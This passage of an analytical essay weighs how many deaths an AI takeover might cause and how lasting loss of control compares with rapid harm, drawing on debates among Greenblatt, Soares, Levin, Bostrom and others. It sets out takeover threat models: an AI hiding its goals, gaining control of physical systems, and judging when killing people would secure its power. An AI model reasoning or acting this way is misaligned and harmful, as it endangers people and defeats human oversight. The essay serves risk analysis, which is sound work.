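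Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however much it had. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Other critics answer that this reluctance may be a human quirk that training wouldn't reproduce in a very capable AI. An AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people just because they were using the matter first, but one that also cares about how it treats those who already exist would. Nobody has shown whether training is more likely to produce the first kind of AI or the second.

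Soares and Yudkowsky raise a further objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want". Even if it did, they expect its other preferences to distort this one. People who want to conserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might likewise want to alter it.

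They also list ways in which an AI could give people what they want and get it badly wrong:

- It grants every wish without safeguards, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but steers the changes towards its own strange preferences.
- It counts all living things almost equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms.

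They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. The cases show that an AI could care a little about people without giving them even a little of what they value. They are weaker support for the claim that people would die, because in two of the four, people stay alive under arrangements they would hate. Soares says that he counts it as killing if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation, and that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore partly about which outcomes to call death. But most of it is about what would happen, since Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

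### Payment from distant or simulated worlds

An AI with no concern for people might spare them because it expects someone else to reward it. Aliens it meets later might trade for living humans or for copies of their minds, though they might prefer people in storage or in a zoo. Another proposal relies on simulations and goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) defends a version in which a civilisation that has kept control of its own AI simulates worlds where an AI has taken over. It then rewards the simulated AIs that spare people, perhaps with ten real planets for each one they give up. At that rate, an AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation gains on average by giving up a planet if it puts the chance that it is simulated above 1 in 11. This works only if some civilisation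 keeps control of its AI, wants to help strangers and keeps to the bargain. Matolcsi worries that survivors might no longer want to hand over ten planets for one. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, rejects the idea that such reasoning will save us.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on such payments. In the discussion of his notes, he gives a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gives a 75% chance that trade would supply the motive, provided the AI takes such trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 84%, close to his original 85%. Without trade, the chance of a motive falls to 35%. If we keep his 15% chance that the motive is not enough, the chance that expansion kills a large share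 of humanity rises from under 30% to about 70%.

He also became less optimistic after further thought. He now puts the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%, and the chance of something like extinction at 25%. If that 25% refers to expansion alone, as his original 15% did, adding the other two causes would bring the total chance of extinction to about a third.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

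Levin, a critic of Greenblatt's estimates, expects a superintelligence to kill either few people or almost everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humanity dies out or that only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like captivity.

These three figures add up to 100%, but they can't all be conditional on takeover, because then only about a third of people would die on average, and Levin's figure for deaths given a takeover is 89%. The numbers fit together if a takeover happens only in the first two cases, which have a combined chance of 37%. The near-total outcome then accounts for 29/37, or 78%, of takeovers, and if about half of humanity dies in the other 22%, the average is 89%. On this reading, the outcomes with few deaths are almost all cases in which no AI takes over. Greenblatt expects a takeover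 to kill 50% of people, so Levin is much more pessimistic.

Levin argues that people would fight an industrial expansion that was destroying their planet, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences to hold until they fail completely, as when a country's army protects its civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it. He compares this to fatal airliner accidents, roughly half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate share.

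One weakness of the analogy is that an AI, unlike a crashing aircraft, can stop killing when people are no longer a threat. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. Levin's argument about resistance also depends on people still having the means to fight, which they might already have handed over to AI systems.

### Killing to win or keep power

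Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI has more to gain from killing people, because they might still defeat it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely at least one of them would benefit from mass death.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them looks easier than watching them all forever. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could protect itself from people almost completely with less than a trillionth of its resources. A commenter on Soares's post similarly argues that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with keeping the person alive.

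Human coups usually kill only a small part of the population, and Greenblatt finds this somewhat reassuring. His critics reply that coup leaders want subjects to rule and goods to sell abroad, while an AI may want neither. Greenblatt argues more convincingly that an AI that is gaining power steadily has little reason to kill people early, because mass killing would unite people against it and could drive away its human allies. Once it is too strong to be stopped, killing people adds little to its security. The dangerous period lies in between, when the AI can kill on a large scale but can't yet ignore the people it spares. Mass killing would be more likely if something, such as a rival or a plan to replace it, forced the AI to act early.

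### Could an AI kill everyone?

An AI that tried to kill everyone might not succeed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he carried out with an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

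They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out the other two. People are so numerous and so widely spread that a disaster which killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer and his colleagues found that an AI would need all of the following:

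- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse

These requirements apply to an AI attacking a world that people still run. After a takeover, an AI would already control the physical systems and would have much less need to hide. The Existential Risk Observatory replies to Vermeer that the AI would also be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. Survivors who could hold out for a decade might not hold out for a thousand years against an AI that kept looking for them.

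An AI could also cause extinction without aiming to, if its industry made the planet uninhabitable. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is a reasonable conclusion about the hazards they studied, but industrial expansion by AI systems already in control is a different case. An AI that killed everyone would still need to be able to operate without human help in order to outlast them.

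### An AI that still needs people

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Much of the knowledge needed is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

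An AI might believe that it could learn to do all this, but its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots as dexterous as humans wouldn't be enough, since most humans can't make a computer chip. If the AI practised first, people would be more likely to notice than if it were only hiding its goals. It could try to persuade or force the right experts to work for it until it had learned their skills, but there are many of them, in many countries.

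One commenter complains that AI Impacts overlooks obvious ways around these problems. For example, an AI with no customers to serve wouldn't have to keep every data centre running. If chips fail at random and last six years on average, 19% will still work after ten years, and the AI could store some as spares. Keeping the electricity on would be more urgent. These partial solutions might give an AI years to rebuild, but trying would still be unsafe.

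The restraint also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, and replies that an AI without them has less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. Such an AI could still have some reason to do so, and later consequences might not deter it. If its goal were to win a contest by Friday, for example, it would not be deterred by a power cut on Saturday. An AI in an erratic state might not consider the danger to itself at all, and Levin notes that present systems often misbehave in such states.

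An AI's need for human labour is better protection against extinction than against mass death. If it needed 100 million people to keep its industry going, almost 99% of humanity could die and it would still have enough workers. But those workers would depend on many others for food, medicine and training, so the number it really needed might be much larger.

An AI would have a reason to keep people alive while it needed them to maintain its machines, but robotic industry would gradually remove that reason. Suppose an AI has taken control and wants above all to keep it. If it lets people live, they have a 5% chance of overthrowing it. If it kills them, it keeps control only if its machines can maintain and replace themselves. Killing people therefore improves its chance of keeping control only if it is more than 95% sure that the machines can do this. It might be 50% sure with untested robots,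 and 99% sure after robots had run its mines, power stations and chip factories for several years. Its need for people would then no longer restrain it.

But people may become less dangerous to the AI over the same years. If their chance of overthrowing it falls to 0.1%, the AI would have to be more than 99.9% sure that its machines could replace them before killing them made sense. People are in most danger from this motive if robots become reliable while people are still a threat to the AI.

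The AI may not have to test its robots in secret, because companies would have good commercial reasons to automate mines, power stations and chip factories themselves. They would automate more as their robots improved. People might see these tests as ordinary economic progress, rather than being alarmed by them as AI Impacts expects. By the end of the process, people would produce little that an AI ruler could tax, even if it had previously profited from their output.

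The same robots would make rapid industrial expansion possible. An AI that neither needed nor feared people would have no reason to attack them, but people would survive the expansion only if the AI was willing to slow it down for them.

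## How should lasting loss of control be weighed against rapid harm?

If an AI took control and spared people, the number of deaths would not measure the whole harm. People might live long, comfortable lives but have no say over their future. To compare this loss with a disaster that kills many people at once, we have to decide how much having a say is worth to them, how much later years should count, and whether never coming to exist harms anyone.

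### What survivors would lose

Survivors would lose self-government. They might still choose their work and friends, but they could no longer decide together how to live, or remove whoever decided for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. Under this definition, handing decisions to AI systems is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems or change the arrangement.

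How bad a lasting loss of control would be depends partly on how the survivors live. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one critic would accept a world in which people receive less than 1% of all income but live well. The critic also thinks such a world is more likely than one of permanent poverty and oppression.

But comfort that depends on a ruler is insecure. Suppose a benevolent AI has a 0.1% chance each year of turning against people. The chance that it does so is about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. An AI whose goals could never change would remove this risk, but any mistake in its idea of what is good for people would be permanent.

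Kulveit and colleagues point out that past tyrannies relied on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A system that runs without people could continue even after people could no longer feed themselves.

Survivors could also lose most of what the future might have held, and how much that matters depends on how value grows with resources. People confined to Earth would have less than a billionth of the Sun's output and none of the energy from other stars. They would lose almost everything if the value of the future is proportional to the energy people can use, but they might lose little if good lives for ten billion people on one planet already achieve most of what matters. Much of the disagreement about whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction comes from different views of how value grows with resources.

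### Could rule by a friendly AI be acceptable?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a kind ruler would still make people unfree. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests and opinions, even if it never interferes. A pet that is free to roam the house is still unfree because its owner could shut it in at any time. Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow adds that people would have a strong incentive to pander to it and would struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

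In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in our choices and nobody could overthrow God. Luck thinks the mistake is to want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that people become decadent and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They succeed if their AI can never act against their interests, but an AI that can do so stops them. Luck thinks the future in which they are stopped is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while a ruler remains able to interfere when that is right, as parents can with their children.

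Luck's conclusion is narrow, since he allows that a friendly superintelligence might be very bad for other reasons and isn't confident that it would be the right kind of ruler. *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls his approach highly problematic if we understand how such an AI works, and even more so if we don't.

The argument is least helpful when an AI has seized power. An agent that wanted people to be as free as possible would rarely have reason to take control without their consent, so the seizure would be evidence that the AI wasn't the ruler Luck describes. Parents are also a poor model for permanent rule, because children grow up and courts can intervene when parents abuse their power.

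Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, because humanity irrecoverably loses its potential. This conflicts with Luck's view less than it seems to, because people could still fulfil much of their potential under a ruler that gave them optimal freedom, though not under one that merely kept them comfortable. Luck shows that losing control need not always be as bad as extinction, but his best case requires an unusually good ruler.

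### Should later harms count for less?

An AI's own discount rate helps to predict when it would act, but how much weight people should give to later harms is a moral question. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace the modern debate to Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a society should save. The discount rate that follows from his theory is

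r = δ + ηg,

where δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, then ηg is 2%, because goods add less to the wellbeing of people who already have more.

This second term applies to goods, so it gives no direct reason to count later lives for less. It also assumes that people will be richer. If survivors of a takeover became 1% poorer each year and η were 1, ηg would be −1%, and their later losses of goods would count for more than present ones.

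Ramsey thought δ should ideally be zero. He called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The argument is that someone's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live, and that distant pleasures and pains only look smaller, as distant objects do. The economist Arthur Pigou wanted the state to protect later generations from this error. Ramsey himself may have been less sure, since he wrote elsewhere that the eventual death of everything on a cooling Earth had a present value of "almost nothing".

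Someone who agrees that δ should be zero can still discount for the chance that later people will never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern did this in his 2007 review of climate change, assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. The philosopher Derek Parfit preferred to count the risk directly when calculating the expected benefit. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the two methods are equivalent, although a rate has the advantage of showing how the risk builds up over time.

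The hazard rate should include only risks that the decision doesn't affect. If a choice could itself cause extinction, we have to count everything that would be lost, without discounting it for the risk that the choice creates.

Beard and Kaczmarek also defend reasons for discounting besides the hazard. One is kinship, an argument they take from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Just as parents may care more about their own children, the present generation may care more about the next one than about remote descendants. If this concern halved with every 30-year generation, the discount rate would be about 2.3% a year. Mogensen accepts that kinship can't fully justify pure time preference, because kinship depends on distance in the family tree and not on the date.

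### A billion deaths now or extinction in a century

The rate can decide which of two disasters is worse, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose one disaster kills a billion people now. The other causes extinction in 100 years and so prevents 100 million lives a year from then on. We count each prevented life like a death, assume that a billion deaths now would not reduce later births, and leave out the deaths of people alive when extinction comes. At a discount rate of r, the later loss is then

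100 million × e^(−100r)/r.

The table also shows what happens if people survive the second disaster but those later lives are worth a fifth less, for example because they are lived under an AI's rule.

| Discount rate per year | Extinction in 100 years | Survival with a fifth of the value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 billion | 18 billion |
| 1% | 3.7 billion | 0.74 billion |
| 3% | 0.17 billion | 0.03 billion |

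At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, extinction in a century is 90 times as bad as a billion deaths now. At 3%, it is only a sixth as bad. The two are equally bad at about 1.75%. If people survive and only a fifth of the future's value is lost, the break-even rate falls to about 0.85%, so the billion deaths are already worse at 1%.

Unlike extinction, disempowerment might also end. At a discount rate of 0.1%, a 1% chance each year of regaining control would reduce the loss of a fifth of the value from 18 billion to 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction therefore has to show both that it would be very hard to reverse and that life under it would be much worse.

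Uncertainty about the hazard makes the distant loss larger than the average rate suggests. If we think a yearly hazard of 0.1% is as likely as one of 3%, the expected loss from extinction is the average of 90 billion and 0.17 billion, or about 45 billion. At the average rate of 1.55%, it would be 1.4 billion. The lower hazard accounts for almost all of the 45 billion because it implies a future with far more people. We can't automatically treat moral disagreement over δ the same way, since it isn't uncertainty about how long humanity will last.

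### Does anyone lose by never existing?

Most of the 90 billion lives in the illustration belong to people who would never exist if humanity died out. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives such lives full weight and argues that a civilisation spread across the stars could contain so many of them that preventing an existential catastrophe matters much more than reaching that civilisation quickly. Bostrom later summarised this result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), writing that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile in theory if they reduce existential risk.

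If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would be worth about 10 million years of flourishing, and so would justify a delay of roughly that length. This assumes almost no discounting of future years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of only about a year.

Others hold that preventing a life harms no one, because nobody exists to be worse off. On this view, extinction matters only for its effects on people who would exist anyway. If we count only people alive today, extinction in 100 years has almost no weight, since nearly all of them will have died by then. The billion deaths now are then worse at any discount rate.

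A broader version also counts people who will be born whatever we choose. If an AI killed 8 billion such people in 100 years, their deaths would outweigh a billion deaths now at any annual discount rate below about 2.1%. But if it let the last generation live out their lives and only stopped them from having children, the harm on this view would be the loss of that choice, not the prevented births. Many people would find such an ending terrible, which is a reason to doubt that harm to particular people is all that matters.

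### Could AI successors make up the loss?

Even someone who counts every future life equally might deny that human extinction would destroy the value of the future, because AI systems could carry on civilisation and might have lives worth living. Carlsmith's remaining doubt about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe comes from this possibility.

In the illustration, for extinction in a century to be less bad than a billion deaths now, the successors would have to supply about 73% of the value of the human lives it prevented, at a discount rate of 1%. At 0.1%, they would have to supply about 99%. If we thought they were equally likely to do as well as people or to have no experiences at all, the expected loss at 0.1% would still be 45 billion.

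A future of conscious AI systems could be worth more than a human one if they were more numerous or lived better than people. A 50% chance that their lives are valuable might then be enough to match the expected value of a human future. Nobody has good evidence about this. We can infer little about whether an AI feels anything from its skill at planning, and even a conscious AI might fill the world with something that neither people nor other AI systems would value.

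In the discussion of a Forethought article, a defender of handing the future to AI systems says he supports this only if people first make them smart, reflective and virtuous. An AI that had seized power against people's wishes would be a poor candidate. Even if it proved an excellent successor to humanity, that would not compensate the people it killed, so their deaths would have to count separately.

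### Superintelligence for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out of the calculation and asks what would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

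(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Discounting lowers it too, because most of the extra years are far away. In this choice between launching now and never launching, a pure time preference of 3% a year reduces the limit from 97% to 44%. So discounting can favour caution when the distant stake is a gain, rather than a loss as in the comparison between two disasters. Bostrom finds that the effect can reverse again if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

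People could also wait while research makes the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining size each year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105). This gives a launch after about nine years, with a 19% risk of killing everyone. Discounting at 3% extends the wait to about eleven years and lowers the risk at launch to 15%.

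The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gets its death rate of 2.5% a year by spreading 40 years of life expectancy evenly, but most people die late in life. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so this figure applies only to fairly short delays.

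The model also gives no weight to whether humans keep the power to govern themselves. Bostrom's limit applies to the chance of extinction, and he notes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, plausibly even 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Even if a takeover were certain and half of humanity died, average life expectancy would still rise if the survivors lived for more than 80 years each.

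By the same calculation, killing 96% of people would be justified if the remaining 4% could then live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy, counting those killed, would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that, so a gain in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a policy, even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does favour speed under many of its assumptions, but Bostrom says it does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to an online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk. His summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach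 the capability quickly and then be prepared to pause before using it fully.

### Extinction soon, extinction later and impatience

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and assume that it takes over decision-making irreversibly. In the best case, its goals match human flourishing and it runs a fully automated economy that grows very fast. In other cases, people die out, either as soon as a misaligned AI takes over or much later, because of an accident or because the AI learns something or gains a new ability.

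How much a delay between takeover and extinction matters depends on the discount rate. If people would otherwise have lived equally well in every year, extinction 50 years after a takeover destroys 95% as much value as immediate extinction at an annual discount rate of 0.1%, 61% as much at 1% and 22% as much at 3%. People who discount very little should therefore take limited comfort from surviving the takeover itself.

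Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would often prefer not to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The result depends on how much people can gain from abundance. Suppose a year of present life is worth 4 and extinction is worth 0. If even unlimited wealth can raise the value of a year only to 5, developing the AI is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is below 20%. If abundance could make a year worth 400, a 98% chance would be acceptable. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion reverses only if there is no upper limit to how much a year can be worth, and even then the planner would give up a great deal for safety.

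*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how extinction risk affects people's patience. A selfish person discounts the future because they may die individually or with everyone else. If their yearly chance of individual death is 2.5% and the extinction hazard is 0.1%, they discount at about 2.6% a year. Someone who cares equally about all members of a family line of constant size discounts at only 0.1%, because births replace those who die individually. In the comparison between two disasters, extinction in a century counts for about 0.29 billion lives at 2.6% and 90 billion at 0.1%.

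A higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, even if they care about later generations, because extinction would leave them with no descendants. That impatience gives them less reason to invest in preventing extinction. Suppose the risk is the same every year. Reducing it from 0.1% to 0.09% adds 111 years to humanity's expected future, but reducing it from 2% to 1.99% adds only about three months, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon anyway.

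The paradox is weaker if the danger is temporary. Suppose people face a 20% chance of extinction during a single transition to advanced AI, and a 0.1% chance each year afterwards. Halving the risk of the transition would then add 100 years to humanity's expected future. Growiec and Prettner's result also describes people's incentives, which may differ from what people ought to do. Growiec and Prettner report that adults in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, human extinction in a century would matter less than a thousandth as much as a single death today. Hardly anyone would defend that judgement, so people's observed impatience is a poor guide to the moral weight of extinction.

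### Do distant stakes swamp present harms?

Low discount rates create the opposite problem, because a government that used them could excuse almost any harm to living people by pointing to a remote benefit. At 0.1% a year, reducing the chance of extinction a century from now by 1.1 percentage points outweighs a billion deaths now. If the rate reflected only a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per century, Toby Ord's estimate for natural catastrophes, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

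*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the special treatment of AI to *Astronomical Waste* and objects to giving the risk of extinction so much weight that the ordinary tools for judging policies no longer apply. The objection is good, but a higher discount rate is a crude way to address it. A 3% rate would also make one death today count as much as about 20 deaths a century from now, even if all of them were certain.

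It is better to ask how long a policy's effects will last. Suppose a safety law has a 2% chance each year of being repealed or becoming irrelevant, and humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of going extinct. The law's expected benefits then shrink by about 2.1% a year, even though people in the distant future matter as much as we do. Most policies' effects fade this way. Preventing extinction or a truly permanent loss of control is an exception, which is why the stakes can be so large. But we need evidence that a policy would prevent either one, and a claimed risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 is usually far smaller than the error in the estimate.

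Morality also limits what we may do to prevent a loss. Someone can believe that extinction would be worse than a billion deaths and still deny that anyone may kill a billion people to make extinction slightly less likely.

Refusing to discount doesn't require the present generation to give up everything. Ramsey recognised that extra consumption matters less as people get richer, so sacrifices by poorer people for richer ones soon stop being worthwhile. In his theory, a society should save until its rate of saving, multiplied by the value of one more unit of consumption, equals the gap between its present enjoyment and the highest possible enjoyment. If consuming c gives a utility of −1/c, which rises towards a ceiling of zero, people should save half their income, which is demanding but still leaves them the other half to consume.

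### When one policy serves both

The interests of present and future people conflict less if a takeover could happen soon. If an AI killed 8 billion people in ten years, a discount rate of 3% would count that as 5.9 billion deaths, even with no weight given to future generations. Preventing such a takeover would protect people alive now and everyone who might come after them. Beard and Kaczmarek likewise conclude that caring more about present wellbeing probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

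Avoiding an AI race is another example. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race between the United States and China could lead either country to cut back on safety and lose control of its AI. The race could also cause a war long before that. Each side would have reason to automate military decisions, which would leave less time to think in a crisis, and either might attack because it feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem intent on running. This would reduce the risks of sudden war and lasting loss of control, though a country that slowed down could still be overtaken.

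A short pause just before developers deploy a very capable system could also serve both aims. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers can test the system itself. If a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, about 62 million people who might have lived would die during a year's delay. That is about 0.8% of the 8 billion people now alive, so the delay would still save more of them than it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

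The interests of living people and future generations diverge once the pause becomes long. If another year would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, waiting would save about 8 million living people in expectation but lose 62 million. Someone who gives full weight to future generations could still favour waiting. A long pause may also need strict enforcement, and Bostrom warns that the enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarian rule. People could then lose control of their future to a human government rather than to an AI.
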